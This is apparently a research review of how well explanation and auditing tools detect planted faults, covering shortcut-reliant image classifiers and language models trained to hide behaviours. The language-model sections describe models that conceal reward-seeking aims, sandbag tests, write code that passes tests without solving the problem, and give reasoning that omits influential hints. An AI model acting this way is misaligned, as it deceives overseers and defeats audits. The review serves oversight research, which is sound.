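On tagged images, all four methods came fairly close to the ideal heatmap. They did better on dog images (0.71 to 0.88) than on knee images, where three of them reached only about 0.5. Results for the stripes were similar. For the blur, no method scored above 0.35 on any task, even though the testers knew where to look. The blur figures are uncertain, however, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

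Even an engineer who suspects the tag can get a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal network's heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal heatmap of the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.76 for the normal network, which ignored the tag, and 0.71 for the faulty one, which relied on it. A bright tag in such a heatmap is therefore almost no evidence of a fault. Integrated gradients separated the two networks better on hand X-rays, scoring 0.46 for the normal network and 0.67 for the faulty one.

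The other two kinds of explanation depend even more on what the engineer already suspects. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the testers supplied them as concepts, but missed the blur. When the testers supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between normal and faulty networks. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Engineers can avoid naming concepts in advance by cutting the images into segments automatically and testing each segment as a concept, but the segmentation software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

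Influence functions, which rank training examples, placed more marked images at the top for faulty networks than for normal ones, provided the test image also had the mark. A common check on such rankings is the share of top examples from the same class as the test image. That share was higher for faulty networks, presumably because all the marked training images belong to one class. An engineer who used this check would trust the faulty network more than the normal one.

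### How much of the negative verdict holds

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps fail to reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about. Their unknown-signal measure supports this for Guided Backpropagation, which scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for the tag across the three tasks. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. Taken literally, these lower scores mean that the three methods produced quite different heatmaps for the faulty and normal networks, even on images without the tag.

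This doesn't mean that the three methods succeeded. Two normal networks that differ only in their random seed may also produce dissimilar heatmaps, as the electrocardiogram networks mentioned earlier did. The paper's tables don't include this comparison. Noise in the heatmaps also lowers SSIM, as Binder and colleagues pointed out, so a value of 0.35 could be due to the fault, the seed or the noise. An engineer with a single network also has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

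The measure also assumes that the engineer sees only images without the mark, which is a stronger condition than not knowing about the mark. In the pneumonia example, half of the held-out X-rays carry the tag, so she would come across heatmaps with a bright corner even if she wasn't looking for one. Finding the fault would then depend on whether she noticed the corner and took it seriously.

The user study addresses this more directly. Two hundred people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Of these, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and gave the others no warning. The median ratings were:

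| What participants saw | No warning, normal | No warning, faulty | Warning, normal | Warning, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and with a warning, only the TCAV group did. But all three kinds of explanation lowered the unwarned participants' median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, and the paper reports these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median for the normal classifier stayed at 4, so people seem to have become more cautious about the faulty classifier in particular. The ranked training examples lowered both ratings equally, which suggests a general loss of confidence.

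The study therefore supports a milder conclusion than the paper draws from it. SmoothGrad and TCAV made unwarned participants hesitate over a faulty classifier but did not lead them to reject it. That is still a poor result for a safety check, since an engineer who is unsure may use the model anyway. The result is also fragile. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty classifier above the normal one, which suggests how much these medians can vary by chance. A rating of 3 doesn't show whether a participant had spotted the shortcut or just found the heatmap confusing.

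### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied later that year with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which used a second machine learning model instead of a person to judge the explanations. For each planted mark, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They computed explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where 50% is no better than guessing. The scale is the same for heatmaps, concepts and training examples.

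Accuracy stands in here for a quantity from information theory. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its average loss $\ell$ in bits is

$$\ell\approx 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}},P_{\text{clean}})$$

where $P_{\text{faulty}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues switched to accuracy because their classifiers were rarely good enough for the approximation to hold.

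The images came from two artificial collections of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the marks were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. Accuracy with integrated gradients was 72% to 83% on dSprites and 99% to 100% on 3dshapes. With rankings of training examples, it was 80% to 89% on dSprites and 68% to 87% on 3dshapes. With a method that extracts concepts, it was 71% to 74% on dSprites and 57% to 72% on 3dshapes. Accuracy on 3dshapes heatmaps stayed at 98% or more even for images without the mark and outside the marked class. A person would see no obvious sign of the fault in those heatmaps.

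They also tested the three SSIM comparisons on made-up heatmaps. Pure noise scored 0.965 for the known signal and 0.996 on the other two measures, about the same as ideal heatmaps, which scored between 0.990 and 1. On their own measure, noise scored 51% and the ideal heatmaps 82%. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023, so the two teams must have computed SSIM under very different conditions. The difference may come from small constants in SSIM, which make any two images score as similar if the pixel values are tiny. Whatever the reason, a scale on which 0.3 is "weak" and 0.75 is "high" doesn't carry over from one set-up to another.

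The reply shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but an engineer couldn't easily use it. The classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled as faulty or not, and all the faulty ones had the same fault as those in the test. The engineer has only one network and doesn't know whether it is faulty. A more relevant experiment would train the classifier on squares and stripes and test it on a different kind of fault.

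The near-perfect scores also leave unclear what the classifier detected. On unmarked images from other classes, it did no better than chance even with the ideal heatmaps, because those images contain no mark for the faulty network to respond to. It did far better with the real heatmaps on 3dshapes, so it must have detected some side effect of the different training. That side effect may or may not appear with a natural shortcut.

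### When the model combines several cues

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) goes beyond simple faults, such as a tag that determines the answer by itself, to tasks in which the network has to combine parts of the image. Each picture could contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, at random positions on a black background. In one of the two simple tasks, the answer was 1 if the large box was present and 0 otherwise. One of the five complex tasks required both boxes for an answer of 1. In another, the answer depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter if it wasn't.

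They trained a network on each task and confirmed that it had learned the rule by testing it on new pictures with every relevant combination of objects. They then measured the share of each heatmap's total weight that fell on the objects that mattered, and counted more than half as a success.

On the simple tasks, most methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the related DeconvNet did not. Guided Backpropagation had been the best of the four methods in the SSIM comparison at marking a known tag, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure as well as the fault. Even the better methods put less weight on the right object when the picture also contained irrelevant objects, although the network ignored those objects.

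Every method performed worse on the complex tasks. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination of objects in any complex task. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted almost every object in the image whichever rule the network followed, so a user couldn't work out the rule from the heatmaps. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case results fell well below the threshold even for the simple tasks.

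Some of these failures may come from the heatmap format rather than any particular method. If the network uses the letter because the small box is missing, the box's absence is part of the reason, but a heatmap has no object to highlight. The failure is still a problem for the user, who generally doesn't know how complicated the network's rule is.

### Searching for shortcuts and repairing them

If heatmaps are hard to read one at a time, software can search a whole dataset for shortcuts instead. The tennis racket example in Chen and colleagues' proposal comes from a real network, which Plumb and colleagues examined without heatmaps. When they covered the people in photographs that contained both a person and a racket, the network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. In one of their examples, a reader could have concluded from a saliency map that the person didn't matter.

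Covering an object can confuse a network, as the work on missingness bias showed, so another comparison used unedited photographs. The network detected 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in those without.

They repeated the test for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. In some pairs, the presence of one object, such as a cat, made the network less likely to report the other, such as a tie. Other pairs, such as birds and sheep, were not correlated in the training data, so a search based on correlations would have missed them.

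Their software repairs the network by adding edited photographs to the training data, for instance with the person or the racket removed, until neither object's presence predicts the other's. Across the 29 pairs, average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections, rose only slightly on balanced data, from 46.2 to 47.3, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original data. The repair worked much better for a network that relied partly on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets, raising its average precision on balanced data from 48.9 to 83.2.

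The engineer can run this search without suspecting a particular pair, but needs a list of objects and a way to remove each one. The search would find a hospital tag only if somebody had already labelled the tags.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups a model's heatmaps by similarity, in the hope that images on which the model uses a shortcut end up in a group of their own. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy under difficult but realistic conditions. Most of the training sets had 800 images, with only eight from each group that contradicted the shortcut. One network learned to recognise smiles from the opacity of a watermark. It was right on 94% of the validation images, which had the same bias, but on only 51% of a balanced test set.

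SpRAy worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. When the shortcut was the watermark, only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. For a network that used a person's gender to predict blond hair, it produced no usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have done the same.

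On tissue slides from two hospitals, the planted shortcut was the colour of the slides, but SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of the picture. The researchers hadn't planted the bar, and in their sample it appeared only on slides of healthy tissue. Drawing attention to a pattern nobody had thought of is close to what the engineer needs from an explanation method. But the researchers didn't test whether the network relied on the bar, so it may have been another false alarm.

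A newer search on sound recordings had better results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them. The software described three of these clearly and the fourth only vaguely, as a "continuous sound" when the real cue was wind. It raised no false alarms for the models that hadn't learned a shortcut. Four cases are too few to estimate how often it would work elsewhere.

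Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of repairing a network, three of which use explanations. Counterfactual knowledge distillation performed best in six of nine tests. It generates altered images that change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label. This raised the smile detector's accuracy on balanced data from 51% to 80%. The method did not improve accuracy on one version of the tissue slides, where retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised it from 75% to 82%.

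The comparison favours the explanation-based methods in several ways. The teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on unbiased data, which nobody would have in practice. The method that retrains the last layer had to reuse images the network had already memorised, contrary to its inventors' advice. Bender also helped to develop the winning method. Most of the rare groups had only two validation images, so the researchers' choice of which version of each repair to use depended heavily on luck.

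### Natural shortcuts may be subtler

In the hand X-ray experiment, Adebayo and colleagues put the mark on every training image of one class and kept only faulty networks that followed it at least 85% of the time. Natural shortcuts are often less reliable and less complete. Later designs vary how strongly the shortcut correlates with the class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) pastes a coloured patch onto a share of the dog pictures in a training set, varying that share in 17 steps from none to all. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses patches, backgrounds and colour tints that match the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time.

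Varying the strength of a planted shortcut doesn't cover shortcuts that work differently. The racket network misses many rackets when no person is present, but a person alone hardly ever makes it report one. Its accuracy on photographs without rackets differs by only 0.5 percentage points between those with people and those without. Adding a person to photographs without rackets would therefore change few of its answers, so its spurious score would probably be below 0.1. By the cut-offs in the X-ray experiment, the network would count as normal with respect to people, even though hiding them changes its answer 63% of the time. To represent this kind of fault, testers would have to plant cues that matter only in combination with the real object, and the heatmaps in Kim and colleagues' experiments did worst when the network combined cues.

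## Planted faults in language models

To plant a fault in a language model, testers usually give it extra training that instils an unwanted habit or aim, such as flattering every user or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. Auditors can ask a language model questions, unlike an image classifier, so testers often also train it not to disclose the fault when asked. Otherwise a direct question would end the test. Auditors who don't know what the fault is then look for it, and the testers compare how often the auditors find it with different tools.

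### Probes, sparse autoencoders and written reasoning

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Many of the tools are designed to interpret these vectors.

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. The usual kind is linear. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

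$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Like TCAV, which finds its concept directions in this way, a probe can only look for something of which the auditor already has examples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, called features, and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

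$$x\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j,\qquad\text{with most } f_j(x)=0$$

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested dictionaries with between about 16,000 and a million features. Another language model labels a feature based on the passages that activate it, for example as "mentions of living rooms".

Newer tools produce whole sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

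$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the rebuilding model. The descriptions preserve 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but nothing in this objective requires them to be true. They are usually right about the theme of a text and sometimes wrong about details, for instance naming a king whom the text never mentions.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and a reader can treat this text as an explanation. It is faithful only if it includes what influenced the answer.

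### Audits by people and by software

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its training process in unintended ways and to conceal this aim. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show which tools helped the teams succeed, and people who have learned the aim can't repeat the test.

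AI agents can repeat an audit as often as necessary. Anthropic describes a test in which agents audited a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation produces dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. AI Beat (2026) reports that agents with natural-language autoencoders identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for other interpretability methods. Earlier automated audits relied on the training data that caused the behaviour, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues emphasise that these agents can succeed without it.

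These figures don't show how often a tool raises a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included harmless models. One team prepared five models, of which two performed below their real ability on certain tests and three had only harmless oddities. A second team of three or four people spent up to 160 working hours trying to identify the underperforming models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and flagging all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

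Probes for deception correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tests, but they also reacted to the harmless oddities, and the team couldn't tell how far to trust them. The most effective method was training on a single correct answer, which restored the full performance of both underperforming models but didn't explain what was wrong with them. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it worked better for removing the fault than for detecting it.

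### A benchmark of 56 models

AuditBench covers more kinds of fault. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using either sample conversations that display the behaviour or documents that describe it. They also trained each copy not to disclose its behaviour, using one of two methods. Together, these combinations make 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with a model, usually with one extra tool, and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

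| Help given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat only | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many passages for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations in which the audited model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| A second model supplies many opening words for the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
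| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that combined training on documents with the weaker training against disclosure. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with the stronger training against disclosure, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

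SAEs made little difference on average but helped greatly in one case. With plain chat, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy, and it found the bias in 8 runs. But it found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

In another case, the planted habit was writing code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. SAE features pointed to the formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The features carried relevant information but weren't useful to this agent. A more capable agent might make better use of them.

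The best results may also depend on how the testers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue passages of text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because these models reproduced parts of the documents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar pattern when it compared each model's outputs with those of a reference model. One version of this method greatly improved on earlier results for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for models trained on conversations.

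As with image classifiers, testers have to confirm that the planted fault is present. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models displayed the planted behaviour more than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. Each model had to display its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed, so a failed audit of one of the other six may not reflect a flaw in the tool.

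### When the model's own explanation is false

An agent with an activation tool may succeed because the tool revealed useful information, or because the model would have revealed the answer in conversation anyway. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by controlling how the model was trained to explain its decisions. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as the colour and horsepower of a car. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give false explanations based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

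An auditing program saw ten decisions, plus the output of at most one tool for those same cases, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The best possible gain from a tool has a limit:

$$A_{\text{with tool}}-A_{\text{without tool}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I}{2}},\qquad I=I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of an ideal auditor, $D$ the set of observed decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the decision on it. $I$ measures how much information the tool's output adds about $Y$ beyond what the auditor already has. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, the tool can raise the ideal auditor's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. This limit resembles the one Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculated for explanations in general.

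The average accuracies were:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

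The model's own explanation was the best source when it was correct and the worst when it was false. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether the explanation is correct. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method that scores each field's contribution, helped in all three cases. SAE features and circuit tracing, which is meant to map the steps of the computation, did not reliably help.

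Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained more than half of the variation in the relevance-patching scores but almost none in the SAE scores. SAE features could indicate that the text mentioned a colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

Even so, the gains from using the model's internals were small. A simple program that didn't use them, and instead took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three cases. This was about as good as gradients, although the program had the advantage of being designed with the information that the rule was a tree. With rules that used four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%.

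### Does written reasoning mention the hint?

A hint experiment tests whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is

$$\Pr\big[\text{reasoning acknowledges the hint}\;\big|\;\text{hint changed the answer}\big]$$

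The hint plays the role of the tag on the X-rays, because the testers know that it influenced the output.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues measured hint acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that gave someone else's opinion more often (53.9%) than hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%).

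The two studies judged acknowledgement differently, so their DeepSeek figures, 39% and 89.9%, do not show that faithfulness more than doubled between models. When Young applied three ways of judging to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave an opinion, agreement between two of the methods was barely above chance.

A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short, and reasoning often repeats parts of the question. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

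Hints are also an unusually easy case, because the researchers know what to look for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in hint experiments but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They also trained two models, each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no sign that either had special knowledge of itself.

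Written reasoning can be useful without being completely faithful. Baker and colleagues, in an argument Young summarises, say that it may still help people detect dangerous behaviour if it tends to correlate with that behaviour. This requires the model to write its reasoning down, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, so it will probably grow as models improve.

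### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse autoencoder (SAE) features correspond to real concepts, a probe built from a few of them should need less data than a probe on raw activations and generalise better to unfamiliar text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then added SAE probes to the choice and checked whether the test result improved. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no advantage when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, logistic regression did better than SAE probes in a direct comparison.

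For eight tasks, the researchers changed the kind of text between training and testing, for example by switching the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than the SAE probe here too. The feature labels gave some clues about why. For example, the probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which had a label about scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature with the most relevant label slightly improved performance on the changed text in this task and one other.

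*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a related failure. Researchers found an SAE feature for refusing requests in chat data, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text. An SAE's features depend partly on its training text, so an auditor can't assume that a feature's label remains correct on other kinds of text.

Ordinary probes also have trouble with unfamiliar data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that access to hidden activations helped somewhat with lie detection, but didn't seem to help with kinds of deception absent from the training data. The probes may have specialised in the kinds they were trained on.

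*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that the idea behind SAEs is sound but their way of computing features is flawed. When a model represents more concepts than it has activation numbers, several combinations of concepts can produce the same activations, and no linear probe can always tell them apart. For each input, sparse coding searches for a small set of concepts that would produce its activations, whereas an SAE estimates the set in a single pass. In a toy example, even SAEs trained with the correct answers failed on a new combination of concepts, while sparse coding recovered all of them. This is a reason to try sparse coding on real models, but it doesn't make the labels on existing SAEs more reliable.

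Kantamneni and colleagues list earlier studies in which SAEs helped to find bias in classifiers and remove it, and did better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce. Each study examined a single example. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, SAEs also seemed good at revealing spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but simpler methods then gave similar results.

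### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted faults may make activation tools look better than they are. Training a model on a narrow habit can leave a concept active even when the prompt is unrelated to it, and an auditor can look for such anomalies. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that training biased some models' activations towards the secret they were supposed to keep, which made activation tools "unrealistically effective".

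Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. An investigating agent edited the prompt in various ways and reran the model. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

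They then gave other agents a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some of the agents could also use activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or SAEs. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, none of these tools measurably improved on reading the conversation alone. The result held for agents based on three families of models, and after a stronger model spent a night trying to improve the tools' settings. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

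The test is limited because anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly. Activation tools matter more for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, where nobody can check the answer.

A common defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and this led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data.

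Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on natural-language autoencoders, doubted that the tool was needed to find the causes of such behaviours. They described four behaviours from that research to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. For every behaviour and model, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. The experiment also began with behaviours that had already been noticed, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can help to scan large numbers of conversations for unusual ones. In the Russian case, a guess from either the tool or a Claude model would still have needed confirmation. That came from the training data, which contained prompts translated into English with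 responses still in the original language.

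## Tests with simulated users

Several of the experiments with planted faults used a program instead of a person to judge the explanations. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Valerie Chen, Johnson, Topin, Plumb and Talwalkar turned this idea into a general procedure called simulated evaluation, or SimEval. It fits between the automatic checks and the study with people in the workflow described earlier. A researcher with ten candidate methods usually can't afford to test them all with people. Training ten small models costs far less, and for tabular data it doesn't require a graphics processor.

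The first step is to generate data. The researcher chooses a dataset, a type of model to explain, and a rule that gives the right answer to the user's question. Software then produces many pairs of an observation $o_i$, which contains what a participant would see, and a label $u_i$, which is the correct answer. If the question is what the model $f$ will output for an input $x_i$, and $E$ is the explanation method, then

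$$o_i=\big(x_i,\;E(x_i,f)\big),\qquad u_i=f(x_i)$$

The second step is to train another model, the agent, to predict the label from the observation, which corresponds to giving participants practice questions with feedback. In the third step, the agent answers new questions, and the researcher records the share it gets right. The researcher trains a separate agent for each explanation method, and one more that receives no explanation. The team warns that an agent's accuracy doesn't predict human accuracy, and that only large differences between methods are likely to appear in tests with people.

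### Predicting the model's output

The first task uses census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The agent receives a record and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The human results come from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested 32 students on several explanation methods.

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
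|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The order is the same for agents and people, but their tasks differed. The agent received an explanation of the same case it had to predict. With LIME, that explanation included the output of LIME's linear approximation of the model, which nearly reveals the answer. When the team supplied only LIME's weights, the agent's accuracy after 1,000 examples was 96.3%.

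Hase and Bansal designed their study to avoid such giveaways. In one test, students saw explanations of some cases and then predicted the output for others. In a second test, they saw an explanation of one case and predicted the output for an altered version of it. The human figures in the table combine both tests. The improvement with LIME was statistically significant, but it rests on 179 answers from a few students, and on movie reviews LIME improved accuracy by only one percentage point. The matching order is therefore weak evidence that agents can stand in for people.

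### Judging the effect of a change

The second task is to determine whether raising one feature, with the other held fixed, would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a positive SHAP score is not a reliable sign that it would. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had already warned against reading the scores this way.

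Following their warning, the SimEvals team built an artificial test with two features, which it presented to people as the height and length of a piece of furniture. The price follows a saddle-shaped function:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=30\pm\big[(x_1-x_1^*)^2-(x_2-x_2^*)^2\big]$$

The turning points $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$ and the sign vary from question to question, and each question has its own newly trained model, so an agent cannot memorise where one model's output rises. The agent receives the two measurements, the price and an importance score for each measurement, and has to predict whether a longer item would cost more. The team also recruited 20 people online for each condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

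| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| Additive model | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

LIME won because its score is the slope of a simple approximation near the item, so the sign of the score answers the question. SHAP instead measures how far the item's length moves the price from its average. If the price peaks at length $x_2^*$ and the model has learned the function exactly, the SHAP score for length is

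$$\phi_2=\frac{25}{3}-(x_2-x_2^*)^2$$

The 25/3 is the average squared distance from the peak in the training data. The score depends on how far a length is from the peak, but not on which side. With a peak at 12, lengths of 11 and 13 both score about 7.3, even though the price rises with length at 11 and falls at 13.

More training would hardly have helped the SHAP agent. Even a reader who knew the exact distance to the turning point, and whether it was a peak or a valley, could identify the side only if one of the two possible turning points lay outside the range of 10 to 15 that the team used. This happens in a quarter of the questions, and the reader would have to guess the rest, so the best possible accuracy is 62.5%. The agent scored 64.9%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so it had probably extracted all the available information.

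The additive model failed for the same reason. Participants saw only the height of its curve at a single point. Someone could have read the answer from the whole curve, so the result counts against the display more than against additive models.

People did significantly better with LIME than in any other condition, but still much worse than the agent, which reached 92.9% after only four examples. Individual results varied widely, and the team thinks that many participants, but not all, learned how to use the scores. In a pilot study, the team gave longer instructions, explaining that a positive score contributes to a high price. Several participants treated this as a rule for answering and ignored the feedback, so the team shortened the instructions. The rule works for LIME but fails for SHAP, so the original wording might have widened the gap between them.

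### Spotting ages filled in with the mean

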